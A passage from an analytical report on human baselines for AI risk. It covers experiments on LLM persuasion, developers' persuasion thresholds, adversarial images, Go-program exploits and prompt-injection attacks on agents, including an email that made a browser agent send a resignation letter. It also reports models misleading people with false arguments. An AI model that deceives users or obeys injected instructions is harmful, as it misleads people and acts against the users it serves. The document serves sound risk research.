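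Campaign advertisements are a relevant baseline because many voters already see them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four models on Americans in August 2025. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, talking to an AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points compared with watching an unrelated video. A campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. The AI's effect is therefore only 6.8 points when the campaign video is the baseline.

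The campaign video for the study's other issue, the minimum wage, appeared as a blank page because of a technical fault, so Chen and colleagues compared the AI's 13.6 points with an estimate of 5.9 points adapted from an earlier experiment. In both comparisons, the format differed as well as the persuader. The typical chat contained 614 words from the AI, far more than anyone can say in a minute, so some of the AI's lead may come from having more time.

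Studies disagree about how AI compares with human persuaders, which is unsurprising given the many possible baselines. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some studies reported AI doing as well as or better than people, that others reported it doing worse, and that the context of each study explained much of the variation.

### Untrained opponents and paid ones

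In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. The debates covered topics on which people tend to have weak, moderate or strong opinions. Some opponents received facts about the participant's background, which they could use to tailor their arguments.

When GPT-4 had this information, it was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of the cases that weren't ties. Those are odds of 64.4 to 35.6, about 81% better than even (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). The 64.4% is not the share of people GPT-4 persuaded, and it doesn't show how far anyone's opinion moved.

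The human debaters also had little reason to try hard, because they earned nothing extra for persuading anyone. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, therefore paid persuaders a bonus for success. Participants took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The share of correct answers was:

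| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Because the questions had correct answers, the experiment could separate helpful from harmful influence, which opinion studies usually can't do. Claude was more persuasive than the humans in both directions. Its false arguments reduced accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, almost twice the 7.8 points by which the human persuaders reduced it. A system that only matched those humans would still have misled many people.

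Participants chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it, but people who took the quiz alone got 30% of the questions wrong. Without that baseline, Claude would seem to have fooled nearly half of the participants.

Claude's advantage shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the last. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Participants who remained confident that Claude was wrong on one question were less likely to follow it afterwards. The human persuaders didn't lose influence this way. People may therefore learn to distrust a persuader that often misleads them, at least on questions where they know enough to notice.

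The result also depended on the model, and the two models tested are now old. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment, but it was better at arguing for wrong answers.

### What makes a model persuasive, and what it costs in accuracy

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science*, covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

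| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Personal information made little difference here, and the different baselines may explain why the debate study seems to show otherwise. The 0.4 points come from comparing AI models with and without personal information, which is the right baseline for estimating how much the information adds. The debate study's 64.4% figure compares GPT-4 using personal information with human opponents, so it includes whatever advantage GPT-4 would have had without that information.

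Using a second model to pick a small open model's replies raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched an older version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive system without a large company's help or safeguards.

The most persuasive models generally made the largest number of factual claims, and they also tended to be less accurate. In fact-checking, 81% of all claims were rated accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence, and 78% with other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (about 6.6) would be inaccurate. The average in their experiments was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% (about 0.9) were inaccurate.

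The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade more people. A developer might therefore be able to make a model more truthful without making it much less persuasive. That would reduce the harm from false beliefs, but limiting persuasiveness alone might not make a model much more accurate.

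Asking for facts doesn't make every model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that the same instructions reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

The accuracy of AI persuasion also needs a human baseline, because human campaigners often make misleading claims. In the 2026 expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the partner had lied, so it would be unwise to rely on listeners to filter out falsehoods.

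### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

The 56 debaters in that study had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost to the AI, 43 returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

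Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by about one point, an increase that could be due to chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It then did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6) and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

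Firestone recommends giving machines human limits in this way to find out where a difference comes from. Here the comparison suggests that the AI's main advantage is the amount of information it can supply. But a safety case should use the AI without these limits, because a campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down. A regulator could require limits on length and speed, though covert propagandists would ignore them.

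The humans also had some artificial handicaps. The platform stopped them from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply, so they couldn't use prepared answers as a campaign's texting team might. They were also strangers to the participants, and the conversations were typed. The results are good evidence about text campaigns, which send billions of messages in an American election cycle, but much weaker evidence about face-to-face conversations with canvassers or friends.

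In another experiment, the researchers tested whether people would give away real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The cause was honest and the sum was small, so the result doesn't show that AI could persuade people to hand over their savings.

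### Lasting effects, and actions as well as opinions

An effect that disappears overnight matters less than one that lasts until an election. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations:

| Persuader | Effect straight after the chat (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) |
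|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The AI's remaining effect was small but detectable (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the humans' was indistinguishable from zero. Even a shift of two points could decide a close vote if a campaign reached enough people. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

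Changing people's opinions and getting them to act also seem to be different skills. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and email address. In their second experiment, people who had talked to a persuasive AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had a neutral chat with an AI. But the models and methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures.

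A developer that tests only whether its model changes opinions could therefore underestimate how well it gets people to act. The study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether they would have collected fewer signatures than the model.

### The scale argument

An AI system could be less persuasive than a person in each conversation and still have more influence overall. Suppose a canvasser talks to 1,000 people and persuades 2% of them, or 20 people, while a model talks to a million people and persuades only 1%, or 10,000. The model would pass a rule that compared the two per conversation, even though it persuaded 500 times as many people.

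The comparison depends on a million people talking to the model. Participants in the expert study spent a median of 14 minutes on each conversation, but the researchers paid them. Voters can ignore a political chatbot as easily as a leaflet. Most of the persuasive effect also fades, and rivals can use AI to push people in the opposite direction.

The same deductions apply to the canvasser. Suppose half the people the canvasser approaches agree to talk, only 1% of those offered a chat with the model accept, and rivals cancel half of both the canvasser's and the model's gains. The last row uses the share of the original effect that remained in the expert study, which was 5% for humans and 14% for AI, although the human figure could be zero.

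| Assumption added | Minds changed by the canvasser | Minds changed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks and the effect lasts | 20 | 10,000 |
| Some people refuse to talk | 10 | 100 |
| Rivals cancel half the gains | 5 | 50 |
| Five to ten months pass | 0.25 | 7 |

When people can refuse to talk, ten canvassers have as much immediate influence as the model. The scale argument therefore depends mainly on how many people will talk to the model. The baseline should also be a campaign's whole staff, since no campaign relies on one canvasser.

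*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tried to include the cost of getting people's attention. It estimated that an AI would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. It still concluded chatbots were probably not a substantial threat to democracy at the time, because traditional campaigns could reach far more people. In that research, AI was about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Newer models have done better than advertisements, but a campaign still has to persuade voters to start a conversation with one.

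Hundreds of millions of people already talk to popular chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If one widely used model favoured one side, it would push its users in the same direction, whereas the effects of thousands of canvassers with different views would partly cancel out. A small bias in such a model might therefore matter more than a very persuasive chatbot that hardly anyone uses.

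Rival persuaders cancel each other out only if they have equally good tools. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could gain power over the outcome by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to them. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer organisations.

The marginal risk of AI persuasion depends on what it replaces. An accurate chatbot might leave voters better informed than the misleading leaflets they would otherwise have read. Nobody yet has good data on how often AI conversations replace other political messages rather than add to them.

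### Developers' thresholds for persuasion

OpenAI originally measured persuasion partly against people. Its 2023 Preparedness Framework made persuasion one of four tracked risks, graded from low to critical. A model rated "medium" was about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a news article. One rated "high" was as persuasive as strong arguments by a country's most effective campaigners for change, and one rated "critical" could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

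OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. It said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it would instead deal with persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

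Under the revised framework, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI didn't explain which of these criteria persuasion fails to meet. The last is the most likely, since opinions usually change gradually and opponents have time to reply. The argument that persuasion isn't a new risk has weakened, because no tool available in 2021 could out-argue champion debaters in thousands of conversations.

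Fortune quoted one critic who called the removal a mistake and an unnamed safety researcher who defended it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks.

OpenAI's decision makes sense if the framework is only for sudden disasters. But rules against political misuse don't measure how persuasive a model is, and without a threshold, no test result requires the company to act. Under the 2023 scale, the results with elite debaters would at least have forced OpenAI to consider whether its models had reached the "high" level.

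Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's policies in a weaker form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI sets graded risk levels for the other three but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can catch an organised campaign on OpenAI's own service, but it can't measure how much the campaign's messages changed people's minds.

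By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and would probably add severe, large-scale harm by doing so. Google calls the threshold exploratory.

Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. This suits the scale argument because it includes human persuaders in their actual numbers. A model could cross the threshold if it reached enough people, even if it were less persuasive than a good canvasser. It could also beat every debater and stay below the threshold if it caused no severe harm.

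Google tested for manipulation in nine studies with over 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), covered public policy, finance and health, and measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. King reports that the AI was least effective on health, and that success in one area did not predict success in another. A company therefore can't use a test on political opinions to judge how well a model could sell a bad investment.

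If a model does reach the threshold, Google may consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public when deciding whether to release it. Competitors' models could then become part of the baseline, as at OpenAI and Anthropic.

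## Attacks on people, software and models

A developer whose AI system is tricked into doing harm can correctly reply that con artists trick people too. But it is harder to set a baseline for attacks than for ordinary mistakes, because an attacker chooses what the system sees. An error rate from normal use is therefore a poor guide to what happens under attack. Suppose that one phrase in a million (an invented figure) makes the hospital's note-taker reveal another patient's record. Ordinary patients would hardly ever say it, but an attacker who found it could use it every time.

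### Altered images

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model make a mistake. Attackers typically use an image-recognition network's parameters to calculate which small pixel changes would push it towards a wrong label. The network may then label a picture of a bear as a truck, while a person still sees a bear, perhaps with faint speckling.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such changes can also mislead people. Because nobody can read off the brain's internal numbers, they designed changes that fooled ten networks at once, hoping these would fool people too. They also blurred the networks' input roughly as the human eye does. The altered pictures fooled two other networks between 57% and 89% of the time.

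The 38 participants saw each picture for about a sixteenth of a second, followed by a burst of random patterns to stop them from studying the afterimage. They had just over two seconds to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". For comparison, they also saw unaltered pictures and pictures with the same changes added upside down. Turned upside down, the changes disturb a picture about as much as they do the right way up, but they hardly affect the networks.

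Most participants made more mistakes on the altered pictures. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, estimates the increase over the upside-down version at 4 to 9 percentage points. The changes also affected which mistake people made. When the researchers altered a picture of an unrelated object, such as an aeroplane, to look like a dog to the networks, people forced to choose between "cat" and "dog" picked "dog" more often than chance.

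People were generally not fooled when they had unlimited time, so Veerabadran and colleagues used a more sensitive test in three larger experiments, each with nearly 400 people. Participants looked at two almost identical versions of a picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. They picked the version the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, even though the changes were much smaller than in 2018. The picture might not show a cat at all, so neither answer was wrong. People were slightly sensitive to the changes but did not mistake one object for another.

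Researchers disagree about how much human and machine vision have in common when it comes to adversarial images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Firestone and a colleague had people label meaningless patterns, and the results suggested some similarity. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed only weakly with the networks, and that agreement fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for details such as the choice of pictures and labels.

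These results give little support to a developer who says that people can be fooled too. The changes fooled unfamiliar networks more than half the time, but raised people's error rate by just a few percentage points, even when people had only a sixteenth of a second to look, much less time than a driver has to read a road sign.

The comparison favours people in one way, because the researchers designed the changes for networks. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why people with plenty of time resist these changes. The brain's feedback connections may make people more robust, or people may be highly vulnerable to a different kind of change that nobody knows how to design. A regulator comparing today's risks can reasonably treat the two explanations alike, because criminals cannot use such changes until someone works out how to design them.

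Networks have also improved since 2018. Veerabadran and colleagues note that larger networks trained on more pictures cope better with distorted images, and that some now outperform people on certain kinds of visual noise. But random noise is a much easier test than changes an attacker has chosen to do the most damage.

### Go programs

Computer programs have played the board game Go far better than people for years, yet researchers trained opponents that reliably beat a leading program with unusual play. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes three attempts to fix this weakness.

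Go should be an easy place to start making programs resistant to attacks. Go programs already play far above human level on average, and because every game is against an opponent trying to win, learning to resist attacks shouldn't make a program worse at ordinary games. The researchers wanted a program that would not make mistakes people could easily correct, and that nobody could reliably beat by using a small amount of computing power to train an opponent.

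Researchers tried training the program on positions from known attacks, training it against a series of new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of the repaired programs resisted the original attack, but none withstood newly trained attackers. In one case, the attacker needed only a slight variation on its old strategy and 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

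Better programs may have closed this gap since then. But the 2024 results show that a system can be much better than people on average and still fail in situations that people would handle easily. A safety case for a system that faces attackers therefore needs separate evidence about the worst an attacker can make it do, however high its average score.

### Is a model more like a deceived employee or a faulty database?

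Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text the model reads, can do serious damage when the model is an agent that can send messages, move files or spend money.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI had trained another model to look for weaknesses, and that model found an email that could hijack the agent when a user asked for an out-of-office reply. Instead of writing the reply, the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter.

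OpenAI said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to online scams. The company wants users to be able to trust its agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". On this view, a model that falls for an attack is like an employee who gets scammed.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and the employer doesn't expect the worker to catch every lie, so its software limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI recommends giving an AI agent the controls that a human in the same job should have. For example, if ChatGPT is about to send an outsider something it learned in a conversation, separate software can block the message or ask the user to approve it. OpenAI doubts that filters alone can stop prompt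 injection, because spotting a well-written attack is as hard as spotting a lie.

Software engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases. The attacker types a database command into a field on a website, such as a surname box, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

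David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), rejects the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. A language model receives its instructions and the document it is working on as a single stream of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the document as data, or train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but both methods only make attacks harder. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for databases.

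The article's preferred term for a model is an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the attacker and uses it on the attacker's behalf. Since developers can't make the model immune to such attacks, they should limit what it can do. The article recommends giving a model only the permissions of the person whose text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email then couldn't open the staff files, whatever instructions the email contained. If the remaining risk is too high, the organisation may have to do the job without a language model.

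Each comparison suggests a different remedy and a different tolerable rate of successful attacks:

| Comparison | Main remedy | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived employee | Training, spending limits and approval for risky actions | Perhaps the rate for careful staff |
| Database flaw | A redesign that removes the flaw | Practically zero |
| Confusable deputy | Permissions that limit the damage | Depends on the damage still possible |

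The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that comparing prompt injection with scams is misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in the product. It says the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that failures are acceptable because people fall for scams too.

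The Decoder is right that the human rate does not by itself excuse the model. The charge of shifting responsibility is only partly fair. OpenAI did advise users to restrict the agent's access and check its requests for approval, but developers have to build most of the controls OpenAI recommended in March. It largely agrees with the NCSC on that point.

As with other failures, the right baseline depends on who or what would otherwise do the work. If an AI didn't make sense of rambling emails, an employee probably would, and the employee might also fall for the attack.

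The tolerable rate also depends on how much damage each success can do. If an organisation can accept a monthly loss of L, expects n attacks a month, and could lose up to d in each success, the chance of success per attack has to satisfy:

p ≤ L / (n × d)

Suppose a shop can accept a loss of £1,000 a month and expects 1,000 attacks in that time. If its agent can refund at most £50, the shop can tolerate a success rate of 2%. If the agent can transfer £100,000, the tolerable rate falls to 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, the shop would need to see about 300,000 attacks fail, with no successes, to show that the agent met that rate, so lowering the amount the agent can transfer is much easier.

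### How often people fall for phishing

A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed one of the largest experiments on how often people click. Over eight active months in 2023, UC San Diego Health sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month, chosen from ten messages.

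Only 1.8% of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about a change in holiday policy, so there is no single human click rate to use as a baseline. A developer could make a model look good by comparing it with the rate for the holiday message, and a critic could make it look bad by using the rate for the password message.

In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the end of the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once, so many who avoided the early messages clicked on later ones. Only 3.5% clicked four or more times.

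Training helped very little. The hospital randomly assigned a fifth of the staff to receive no training after a click, and the rest to receive one of four kinds of lesson. The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, so many people hardly looked at the material. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

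A careful, well-trained colleague may therefore be a much stricter baseline than the average employee. OpenAI's phrase "security-aware colleague" describes the stricter baseline. The Decoder worries that the public will accept the average employee instead.

### How often attacks on models succeed

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition to attack 13 leading models. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

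Newer models have done better on some tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's own report on the model, in which no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

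OpenAI published figures for GPT-6 Sol in October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% for resisting direct attempts to override its instructions, but 97.13% when the attack was in outside content. If the second score is the share of attacks that failed, about 1 in 35 succeeded.

The risk also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. A hospital that bought the screen-controlling agent because of the coding result would be judging its risk by the wrong reference class.

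Perfect scores need caution too. By the rule of three, no failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3% in similar ones, and it is even weaker evidence about new kinds of attack. OpenAI reported in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used tests, which had become too easy to tell strong models apart. It now trains an attacking model to find harder cases.

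### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a 1% success rate, 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
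|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

To keep the chance below 1% over 100 attempts, the model would have to resist all but about 1 attempt in 10,000.

The same arithmetic applies to an organisation's staff, because an attacker may need only one of them to click. If a phishing email fools 1.8% of people and goes to 100 employees, the chance that at least one clicks is about 84%. For the holiday message, the chance would be 97% with only ten employees.

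Attempts are seldom fully independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan test that used very strong attacks. The last column shows what the formula would predict from the single-attempt rate:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

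The measured rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some attacks almost always fail and others succeed easily. Opus 4.6 shows a similar pattern when it controls a screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, which would imply near-certain success within 200 attempts, but attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The formula is still a useful warning, but developers should measure repeated attempts directly. An attacker who learns from each failure might even do better than the formula predicts.

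A reader also has to check how many attempts a quoted rate covers. The Decoder's article on OpenAI says that targeted attacks on Opus 4.5 succeed more than three times out of ten, which matches the 33.6% rate for ten attempts. The rate for a single attempt was 4.7%, and in the public competition it was 0.5%. The same model can therefore appear to have a failure rate as low as 0.5% or as high as 63%, depending on the attackers' skill and persistence.

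### Why click rates and attack success rates don't match

The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 30.8% for the holiday email measure different events, so comparing them doesn't show that the model is much harder to fool than a person. Ho and colleagues counted a click as a failure, even though someone who clicks on a real phishing link might still refuse to type in a password. A successful attack on an agent usually means that the agent has already carried out the attacker's instruction.

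Suppose 1,000 phishing emails reach a company's staff each month (all figures are invented). If 10% of the recipients click and 10% of those give away a password, the attacker gets ten passwords. If an agent handles the same emails and follows the instructions in 2% of them, it carries out 20 harmful actions. The staff's click rate is five times the agent's failure rate, but the agent causes twice as many incidents. Whether the agent does more harm depends on its permissions.

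The attackers also had different opportunities. UC San Diego Health sent its employees fixed messages once a month, and some presumably never opened them. The competitors who attacked AI agents could rewrite their messages repeatedly. People might do much worse if hundreds of skilled attackers spent weeks refining messages to fool them.

An employee and an AI agent could be fooled at the same rate per message and still cause very different losses. The employee might read a hundred emails in a day, while the agent could read thousands of emails and web pages and so encounter more attacks. The comparison therefore has to cover a month of work or a fixed number of completed tasks, as well as single messages.

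A fairer experiment would give employees and an agent the same inboxes, tasks and permissions. The same attackers would make the same number of attempts to deceive each, and the researchers would measure how much money or private data the attackers obtained. They could then repeat the experiment with an employee supervising the agent, since that is how many companies would use it.

### Suspicion, warnings and updates

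A receptionist who heard a hundred versions of the same false story in one afternoon would grow suspicious and warn colleagues. An agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones can be fooled by the hundredth version as easily as by the first. Organisations can partly compensate by keeping records. The NCSC article recommends logging what the model reads and does, because attackers usually have to refine their attacks and their failed attempts may reveal them.

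People's suspicion doesn't always protect them either. The hospital's employees knew that it ran phishing tests, but the number who had clicked at least once still rose steadily over the eight months.

People tend to fall for different tricks, but copies of a model share weaknesses, so an attack that works on one copy will probably work on many others. An attacker could refine it in private on one account and use it against thousands of users before anyone noticed. Running different models might give some protection. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 successful attacks on the open model Qwen, none of which worked on any of the closed models.

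But a developer can repair every copy at once, as Waymo did with its cars after the power cut. After finding the resignation attack, OpenAI trained a new version of the Atlas agent to resist such attacks and sent it to all users. According to The Decoder, the agent now notices that email and asks the user what to do. By contrast, eight months of phishing training hardly changed how often the hospital's staff clicked.

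This advantage depends on the update working. *The model regressed. The harness shipped* reports that attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 9.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, up from 6.0% against the version it replaced.

An update can also stop the known attack but not a close variation of it, as happened with the Go programs. A developer should therefore let new attackers adapt to each repaired version, and measure how much time and computing power they need to break it. If attackers need only 8% of the computing power used for the repair, frequent updates may not be enough. OpenAI hopes to stay ahead by using far more computing power than most criminals could afford, and by letting its attacking model see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see.
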